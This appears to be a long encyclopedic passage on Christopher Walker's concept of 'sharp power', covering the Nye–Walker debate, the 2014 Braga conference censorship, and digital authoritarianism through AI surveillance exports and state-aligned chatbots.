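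Walker's favourite illustration is much less subtle. In July 2014 the European Association for Chinese Studies held its conference in Portugal, starting at the University of Minho in Braga. The local organiser, Sun Lam, had applied to a grant programme run by Confucius Institute Headquarters in Beijing. According to the association's *The Deletion of Pages from EACS Conference materials in Braga*, the application form stated that the laws of both China and the host country would regulate the conference. The grant covered the book of abstracts, while members' fees paid for the separate conference programme. Sun Lam still sent Beijing a draft of the programme on 4 July, and an official told her by telephone that it was splendid.

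Xu Lin, a vice-minister and the head of Confucius Institute Headquarters, arrived on the evening of 22 July, after about a hundred participants had collected their conference materials. She objected to some of the abstracts and to a page about the Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation, a Taiwanese body that had sponsored these conferences for more than twenty years. She had her staff take all the remaining materials to the flat of a Confucius Institute teacher. The next day more than three hundred people registered and got no programme.

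Xu would release the programme only if a large logo replaced the foundation's text. Carmen Mendes, the co-organiser at Coimbra University, refused to alter the page but let the staff remove it, which left an obvious gap. That evening they removed three leaves from the programme and one from the abstracts, which also contained restaurant tips and details of a Taiwanese library's book donation. When the association's president, Roger Greatrex, found out, he had 500 copies of the foundation's page printed and handed out on the bus to Coimbra. In its *Letter of Protest at Interference in EACS Conference in Portugal, July 2014*, the association said that nobody had censored its conference materials before.

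Staff from Confucius Institute headquarters tore out the pages on Xu's orders, as Walker correctly wrote in his earlier essay *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, but in the 2026 interview he says that representatives of the local institute did it. The distinction matters a little, because the pressure at Braga came from a grant and a visiting official, and hardly at all from the institute's place inside the university. Braga is good evidence of what Chinese officials wanted and how far they thought a modest grant entitled them to go, but weaker evidence of quiet leverage on campus, because everyone noticed and the censorship failed.

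### Nye's "old threat"

Nye replied twice in January 2018, first in a column that Asia Times carried and then in the Foreign Affairs article *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, where he called sharp power "a new term that describes an old threat". He meant information warfare, the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes, which he classed as a type of hard power. In the 1980s, for example, the KGB used a small New Delhi newspaper to start a rumour that American weapons experiments had produced AIDS. Nye thought the internet had made such operations faster and cheaper but had not changed the basic method.

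Walker answered on 1 February, in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2018). He wrote that information warfare was part of what these governments did, but "by itself an inadequate description". He argued that the term left out much of China's activity in Latin America and Russia's in Central Europe.

On this point Walker is right. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press removed about 300 articles from a Chinese website after a regulator threatened to block all its journals in China. Nobody deceived the publisher, which knew what was at stake. But the example also supports Nye's other claim, that sharp power is a type of hard power, and Walker's column doesn't address that claim. Much of the argument is about where hard power ends. Nye defines hard power as coercion or payment of any kind, and a threat to close a market is coercion. Walker limits it to "military might or raw economic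 coercion", which leaves room for sharp power as a separate category.

Walker gives a better answer in his July essay to the charge that the threat is old. China can apply pressure through thousands of businesses and university partnerships inside Western countries, while Moscow had few such ties during the Cold War.

Nye and Walker also disagreed about how democracies should respond. Nye's test was openness. He thought democracies should accept the Chinese news agency Xinhua's broadcasts under its own name as soft power, but expose China Radio International's secret backing of 33 stations in 14 countries. He would treat a Confucius Institute as harmless until it interfered with academic freedom, while Walker was suspicious from the start because Beijing controlled the institutes' staff and teaching. Nye worried that democracies would overreact, close down legitimate exchanges and damage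 the openness that makes them attractive. He also thought China could gain soft power by loosening its control of civil society. Walker considered that advice hopeless because the party's main goal is to stay in control.

Nye did not reject the term altogether. In *Soft power* (2021), a look back at his own concept, he used sharp power to illustrate the difference between coercion and voluntary choice.

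### Who does it, or how?

Chinese officials rejected the label "sharp power". On 2 March 2018 Wang Guoqing, spokesman for China's top political advisory body, told reporters that it reflected double standards and Cold War thinking, according to the state-run Beijing Review (2018). He complained that when Western countries communicate across cultures, people call it soft power or smart power.

*What Sharp Power?*, a contributor's post on the blog of the University of Southern California's Center on Public Diplomacy, makes a more careful version of this argument. It says that Walker and Ludwig's definition depends on who is acting and hardly on how they act. As evidence, it quotes their statement that the political systems of Russia and China "invariably and fundamentally color their efforts", even when the activity looks like normal public diplomacy. The post asks how a Chinese New Year party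 could serve a hostile purpose, and suggests that China has mixed hard and soft power badly, which makes its power "unsmart".

The blogger is right about the sentence but less convincing about the New Year celebration in Buenos Aires. According to Cardenal, the Chinese embassy worked behind the scenes to turn a grassroots event run by a mostly Taiwanese community into one about the People's Republic. That criticism is about how China acted, and another embassy that did the same to an exile community's festival would deserve it too.

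Ibarra (2019), in *China Hates "Sharp Power," but the Feeling Is Unfounded*, a student post, defends the concept against Beijing but admits that the original version discriminates against authoritarian states. Ibarra proposes applying the term to any country that uses deception and manipulation to undermine another's regime. According to the Asan Forum article, too, China and Russia are not the first or only users of sharp power. Walker had already moved some way in this direction, perhaps unintentionally, because the key sentence of his 2018 definition mentions no type of government. But the rest of the essay still treats sharp power as something authoritarian states do.

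Duck of Minerva's *Not everything outside the Pentagon is "soft power"* makes a different objection, that terms like this take people further from precise debates about policy. That seems fair when one label covers a Russian troll, an Azerbaijani bribe and a Chinese grant form, since each calls for a different response from a different part of government.

### Do democracies use sharp power?

In 2026 Kempf suggested to Walker that if people used these words lazily, they would call everything a democracy does soft power and everything an authoritarian government does sharp power. Walker replied that one should consider "the effects of the engagement and the way that the power is exercised". The same instrument can serve either kind of power. An international broadcaster can exercise soft power by giving people a wider range of views, or sharp power by promoting one government's line and sidelining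 everyone else's. He placed Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia in the first group and the Chinese network CGTN in the second.

This improves on the 2017 text because it allows, in principle, that a democracy could use sharp power. Walker said that some people in democracies might be tempted to silence others and called the idea "deeply inadvisable", but he did not say whether any democracy had done it. Kempf then raised the example of Sefton Delmer, who produced British radio broadcasts in the Second World War to manipulate German listeners. Walker answered that democracies should keep their values and be more assertive, but did not discuss Delmer.

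Eight years earlier, Nye had described two peacetime cases as sharp power: secret American funding for anticommunist parties in Italy's 1948 election, and the CIA's covert support for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anticommunist organisation of intellectuals. The Congress is less clearly sharp power under Walker's test, because it arguably broadened debate even though it hid who was paying. People who suspect a double standard are unlikely to accept the test, since it may excuse covert funding for a good cause.

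Walker's test is also difficult to apply because it depends on effects, which the 2017 researchers could not measure. When he explained why CGTN differs from Radio Free Europe, he pointed to who controls the editors, which is sensible to check but is a fact about the broadcaster rather than its effects. A better rule would probably combine his test with Nye's and count influence as sharp if it hides its sponsor or silences other people. The CIA's secret funding would count as sharp under the first criterion and Braga under the second.

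### The word and the practice

Kempf introduced the interview by saying that the term was popular nearly ten years ago but has "largely fallen out of favor", even though the practice has become more common. Some scholars still use the term, including Pareishvili (2026) in *From Soft Power to Sharp Power*, a study of how Russia exploits Western academic work in its messages to Western audiences.

Walker agreed that the practice has grown. He said that China, Russia and the Gulf states had kept investing, while democracies had not invested enough to compete and their independent media had become weaker. He also thought the Chinese Communist Party had very effectively marginalised its critics in Chinese-language media abroad. Most of this concerns how much effort the governments make, and some of what he said is evidence against growth. Several democracies have cut back or closed their Confucius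 Institutes, and many now screen foreign investment. As Walker understands it, the institutes have expanded in southern Europe, the Balkans and Latin America instead, so some of the pressure may have moved to countries with fewer China specialists.

### Walker's proposed responses

The 2017 report had put a lot of faith in exposure, and so had Nye, who called openness the best defence. Five years later Walker was less hopeful. *Rising to the Sharp Power Challenge* (2022) says that a handful of democracies have responded well and that most societies are "dangerously underequipped". He returned to the subject in *Defending Democracy in an Age of Sharp Power*, the 2023 book he edited with William Dobson and Tarek Masoud, the co-editors of the *Journal of Democracy*. In *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, which is drawn from the book and overlaps with the 2022 essay, he writes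 that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gives democracies six tasks:

- bring non-governmental groups into decisions that authoritarian governments prefer to settle privately with a country's leaders
- stop foreign governments from co-opting local elites
- defend free expression in universities, publishing, technology and entertainment
- set up "knowledge hubs" in individual countries, where specialists, journalists and watchdog groups share what they know about Chinese and Russian influence
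- compete with Chinese and Russian state media around the world
- agree on technology standards that favour transparency and accountability

The knowledge hubs are the most concrete of these, and they address a shortage the researchers found in all four countries in 2017. The advice on elites is the thinnest. Walker says that ordinary transparency measures don't work well against co-optation and that "new initiatives" must tackle it, but he doesn't describe any.

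His 2018 essay is more useful on free expression than the later list. It argues that universities and publishers need common standards so that Beijing can't pressure them one at a time. A publisher that is alone in refusing a censor's demand may lose the Chinese market to a rival that complies. If publishers refused together, China's own scholars would lose access to most of the world's journals. No such standards existed in 2017. Cambridge University Press reversed its decision to block articles in China after academics protested in August, but by October Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, had blocked hundreds of articles on its Chinese site.

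## Technology, AI and the move to CEPA, 2019 to 2026

On 16 May 2019 Walker testified before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence at a hearing on China's "digital authoritarianism", meaning authoritarian governments' use of digital technology, including AI, to watch, censor and manipulate people. Most of his statement, *China's Foreign Influence and Sharp Power Strategy*, was about subjects he had covered before, such as publishing, Confucius Institutes and state media. Only a few paragraphs dealt with technology, and he said that a full treatment was beyond the statement's scope.

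Walker told the committee that Beijing was increasingly using machine learning to merge censorship and surveillance into "comprehensive social management". He expected this to extend to predicting what individuals would do and when groups might act together. He also cited researchers who had noticed that Chinese censors had removed dozens of articles, some from the 1950s, from the online editions of Chinese journals. The scholar Glenn Tiffert pointed out that a government that gathers such sources on its own servers can change the historical record for readers in every country. Walker thought machine learning would make this kind of censorship more precise and complete.

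Another witness, the Cornell political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, asked for more precision about "the size and shape of the challenge from Beijing". The request was fair because most of what Walker said about AI was a forecast, and he gave no figures for it.

### "The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power"

Eight months later, Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2020) expanded those few paragraphs into a full argument in *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*. Shanthi Kalathil was then the Forum's senior director. She had co-written *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, a 2003 book on the internet under authoritarian rule, and in January 2021 she became coordinator for democracy and human rights on President Biden's National Security Council.

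The essay opens with Wikipedia. In October 2019 the BBC reported more than a thousand slanted edits to nearly two dozen articles on subjects sensitive to China. One edit changed the description of Taiwan from "a state in East Asia" to a Chinese province. The BBC could not prove who was responsible. Search engines and voice assistants such as Siri draw on Wikipedia, so anyone who changes an entry can also change the answers people get elsewhere.

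The main argument starts with surveillance equipment. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had "safe city" surveillance projects in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Russian companies were selling systems modelled on SORM, which gives the Russian authorities copies of all internet traffic. Walker and his co-authors therefore argued that the buyers included democracies, not just "a small club of eager dictators". Poorer countries that badly wanted better internet access were sometimes willing to overlook the political risks.

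Equipment from a state-linked Chinese firm may also send data back to China. The essay mentions facial recognition, translation services and data-visualisation programs, and says that one major producer belongs to a state-owned enterprise under the party's Central Propaganda Department. The authors write only that the party-state "may gain access" to the data.

Machine learning would make such large amounts of data useful. People constantly produce data when they shop online, use loyalty schemes or run vacuum cleaners that map their floors. Software can infer a person's habits, preferences and even illnesses from this data. A government can use the results to monitor people, or to send each person the message most likely to influence them, perhaps with a deepfake video. The data would also help Chinese developers improve their products, including programs that post automated comments.

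The paper's last concern is international rules. Russia had used treaty proposals and intergovernmental meetings to promote a definition of cybersecurity that includes control over information as well as protection against hacking. If other governments accept that definition, censorship starts to look like an ordinary security measure. Technical standards also matter because they determine how the next generation of equipment works before most buyers have thought about it.

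The essay's best example is ECU 911, Ecuador's network of surveillance cameras. A Chinese loan paid for it, and Huawei and a Chinese state-owned enterprise built it. President Rafael Correa's government had negotiated the loan without meaningful public debate, as Walker told Congress in 2019. Officials presented the network as a tool for policing and emergencies, but the New York Times found that Ecuador's intelligence agency could also see the footage. The case supports the point about sales but not the one about data, because the essay gives no evidence that any footage reached Beijing. It is also mildly encouraging, since local civil society groups' work informed the reporting.

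Walker and his co-authors limit their own argument, writing that China and other autocracies "cannot simply will into existence overseas replicas of their surveillance ...". A system's effect depends on the people who use it, on a country's legal safeguards, and on how well democracies defend their values in international bodies. Their argument is more careful than the talk of "exporting authoritarianism" that they were criticising, but it also makes it hard to separate the harm from the technology from the harm a bad government would have done anyway.

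They proposed four responses. Three mostly repeat what Walker and Ludwig had recommended in 2017 and 2018: a renewed commitment to free expression, common standards, and more expertise on China and Russia. The fourth, which is new, is for governments and civil society to set rules for technology and examine what their countries import. They concede that technology from democracies isn't automatically good for freedom either. They put their trust in open argument, such as the outcry after a whistleblower revealed Google's work on a censored search engine for China. But the advice lacks detail. For example, apart from having civil society groups keep watch, the essay doesn't explain what a city should do with a Huawei system it has already bought.

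### The Forum's reports on AI

The Forum published several reports on AI while Walker oversaw it, none of them written by Walker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, part of a series on sharp power, Nicholas D. Wright argues that authoritarian governments can train AI on a combination of "broad data", the mass of information that phones and other devices produce, and "ground truth data", high-quality information such as tax returns and medical records. Wright wants democracies to keep the two in separate silos, against the usual advice to integrate data. This proposal is more specific than anything in the 2020 essay, but it would have drawbacks, because medical research and public services often benefit from linked records.

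Beth Kerley, the Forum's specialist on emerging technology, edited the 2022 volume *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*. In it, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment surveys the spread of AI surveillance and attempts to regulate it. He concentrates on fragile democracies and hybrid regimes, where checks on the government may be weak but activists can still investigate. Eduardo Ferreyra, from an Argentine civil rights group, writes about the obstacles to such investigations. Danilo Krivokapic describes how his organisation, the SHARE Foundation, drew national and then international attention to Huawei's smart cameras in Belgrade.

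The most ambitious of the reports, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, came out in early 2025. In it, Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, covers AI surveillance, brain-reading and virtual-reality devices, quantum computing and digital currencies. He groups these technologies because each one produces new data, opens up data that people had protected, or helps a government combine data.

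Weber's section on AI is the strongest. Hundreds of Chinese cities have a "city brain", a system that combines traffic cameras, energy meters and city records in one command centre. The software helps the police decide where to send officers and distinguish protests they can ignore from those that threaten the regime, so protests have less time to grow. The section on brain-reading is much more speculative. Weber cites a Chinese police academic who considered using brainwave monitors in interrogations, but he admits that current devices worn outside the skull are very inaccurate.

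Weber also considers whether China's methods can spread. In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that China's system was too expensive for most governments, and that Russia's more legalistic methods would be cheaper for them to copy. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money, and that China makes buying easier with free trials, subsidies, state loans and, in Ecuador's case, a deal that involved payment in oil. Weber's account of who can buy the equipment is convincing.

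Other sceptics say that the equipment matters less than China's police and informers, which nobody can export. Weber points out that East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, while China a decade ago had about one uniformed officer for every 700. The Chinese figure leaves out informers, so the comparison doesn't settle much. Zambia is better evidence, because officials there had failed to get into the phones of opposition politicians until Huawei engineers helped them, which shows that a seller can supply some of the missing skill. Even so, Weber reports that some governments with huge surveillance systems use the data "haphazardly and inefficiently", much as one would expect from the 2020 essay.

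### Walker on China, Russia and AI in 2025

On 20 February 2025 Walker testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had also heard from him in 2018. In *China as the Keystone of a Global Network of Autocracies*, he argued that China makes a group of authoritarian states stronger than any one of them would be alone. His main evidence was the war in Ukraine, for which Iran made drones, North Korea sent troops, Belarus served as a staging ground, and China gave Russia diplomatic cover and repeated Russian propaganda. He warned against dismissing such relationships as "marriages of convenience".

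Walker now made technology central to this account. He argued that a government that buys Chinese surveillance equipment to control its population comes to depend on the supplier. It then reliably votes with China in international bodies, where China is trying to weaken the rules on privacy and free expression. This is plausible, but Walker gave no voting figures to support it.

He also discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model had attracted worldwide attention the month before. He saw its censorship of the Tiananmen Square crackdown as an export of authoritarian norms and called it "only the tip of the iceberg". He expected generative AI and virtual reality to make propaganda more persuasive and more personal.

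The testimony overstates how fast the network was growing by listing Argentina among six countries admitted to BRICS from 2024. Argentina had turned down the invitation in December 2023. Brazil and India, two founding members, also fit poorly in an autocratic bloc.

Two months later Walker gave opening remarks at an event on Weber's report, according to the Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025). He recalled that fifteen years earlier many commentators had expected "liberation technology" to break down censorship. In China, he said, technology instead "functions as a lever to keep the powerful on top". He thought the Chinese system "may for now be unique", but that companies such as Huawei gave it ways to spread. He noted that Venezuela's ruling party had turned a digital ID system from China into an instrument of power.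 He asked democracies to offer an alternative vision but did not describe one.

All of this is about what governments do with AI. Walker has taken no known public position on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on the risk of people losing control of AI.

### The 2020 predictions and later evidence

The prediction about sales has held up well. According to Weber, Chinese AI surveillance products have reached more than eighty countries, and two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, had about 34 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras in 2024. The eighty include established democracies, so the total is weak evidence of repression. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a study that Walker cited in his 2025 testimony. They found that autocracies and weak democracies buy a disproportionate share of this equipment,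 and buy more of it when they are cracking down on their own people.

There is much less support for the idea that the data flows back to Beijing. Weber relies on Chinese laws of 2017 and 2021 that oblige companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. These laws allow Beijing to demand the data, but they do not show how often it does. Walker's wording still became firmer. In 2020 he said the party-state "may gain access", while in 2025 he spoke of it "siphoning off data from insecure surveillance cameras" and cited no source.

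The authors were right about monitoring in China itself. At the Hoover event, Weber cited an estimate that the authorities could see, on two screens, what about 20 percent of the population was doing. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) concludes that the party increasingly keeps control "through algorithms rather than force". That is probably an overstatement, since the government used mass detention together with digital surveillance in Xinjiang.

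The evidence on targeted persuasion is mixed. *Testing the Limits*, a 2026 Forum report by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, describes a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its users planned and documented "cyber special operations", including smear campaigns against Beijing's critics. This shows Chinese police using an American AI product for propaganda, but not that the messages were tailored to individuals or changed anyone's mind.

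The 2020 essay also missed chatbots. A chatbot that won't discuss Tiananmen censors the answer for every user, without needing personal data. ECFR's *Borrowed mouths and laundered messages* reports that Chinese AI tools in Europe appear to promote the same ideas as China's other influence operations. The 2020 essay's opening story about Wikipedia anticipated this better than its warnings about deepfakes.

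Nobody has yet won the contest over standards. Wong (2026) reports in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a Chinese vice minister promoted China's role in shaping UN rules on AI at a meeting that May, and adds that the norms are still being defined. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who spoke at the Hoover event, said that China takes part heavily in open engineering bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, but also tries to move their work to UN organisations, where governments make the decisions and China can count on support from friendly ones.

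### From NED to CEPA

Walker left NED after 13 years, probably at the end of June 2025. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Saying "Farewell" to NED Vice-President Christopher Walker* gives no reason for his departure. At a staff meeting shortly before he left, he said that "NED stands by the underdogs" and that it should make emerging technologies "work in asymmetrical ways" for them. He presumably meant tools that help a small group of activists more than they help a government. The 2020 essay had warned that authoritarian governments might gain the long-run advantage unless democracies responded with more purpose, so he was stating a goal. The farewell notice gives no examples of technology working this way.

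Walker joined CEPA that July and leads its research agenda and external affairs strategy, with a focus on cooperation between the United States and Europe. CEPA's president, Alina Polyakova, welcomed his expertise on "Europe, China, and tech-related issues". A few months earlier, in the Forum's report, Weber had disputed her 2019 argument about the cost of Chinese surveillance.

Walker's CEPA biography lists no articles written for the think tank, and both of his 2025 statements on AI predate his move there. He has given the fullest account of his views since then in his April 2026 interview with Democracy Paradox, where he said that Chinese and Russian media attack democracies and "rarely tout their own achievements". This description fits Russia much better than China. ECFR describes Chinese messages in Europe as full of high-speed trains and new cities, and Walker himself told the commission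 in 2025 that China's propaganda relentlessly advertises the benefits of its system.

### The Forum under Kevin Sheives

Kevin Sheives now directs the Forum. He wrote the overview of *Testing the Limits*, and Alexander Cooley, who had written with Walker about zombie election monitors, wrote the chapter on Russia. The report keeps the term "sharp power" and traces its approach to the Forum's work of nearly ten years ago. Sheives argues that the same governments now face fewer obstacles because international institutions are weaker, surveillance is cheaper, and the United States and some European countries have cut their funding for democracy abroad. NED sued the US government in March 2025 for withholding funds that Congress had approved.

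Some of the report's evidence updates Walker's older examples. Chinese GONGOs, the state-run "non-governmental" groups he wrote about in 2016, have increased their interventions at the UN Human Rights Council sixteenfold since 2018. In April 2026, Zambia cancelled RightsCon, the world's largest annual meeting of human rights and democracy advocates, after Chinese officials worried about criticism from Taiwanese participants. A similar objection at a 2014 conference in Braga had led only to the removal of a few pages from the programme.

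Other parts go beyond what Walker covered, especially on policing. China trained up to 20,000 foreign police officers between 2000 and 2025, including officers from 82 percent of the world's authoritarian regimes. This bears on whether surveillance can spread, since sceptics had said that other countries lacked trained security forces like China's.

The report only partly supports Walker's picture of a network with China as its keystone. Like Walker, it describes cooperation that has become material as well as diplomatic, with North Korean troops fighting for Russia and Iran using Chinese and Russian technology against protesters. But Sheives writes that Moscow has apparently lost allies, or seen them weakened, in Syria, Venezuela, Iran and the Sahel, which he calls a "temporary and partial breakup" of the network.
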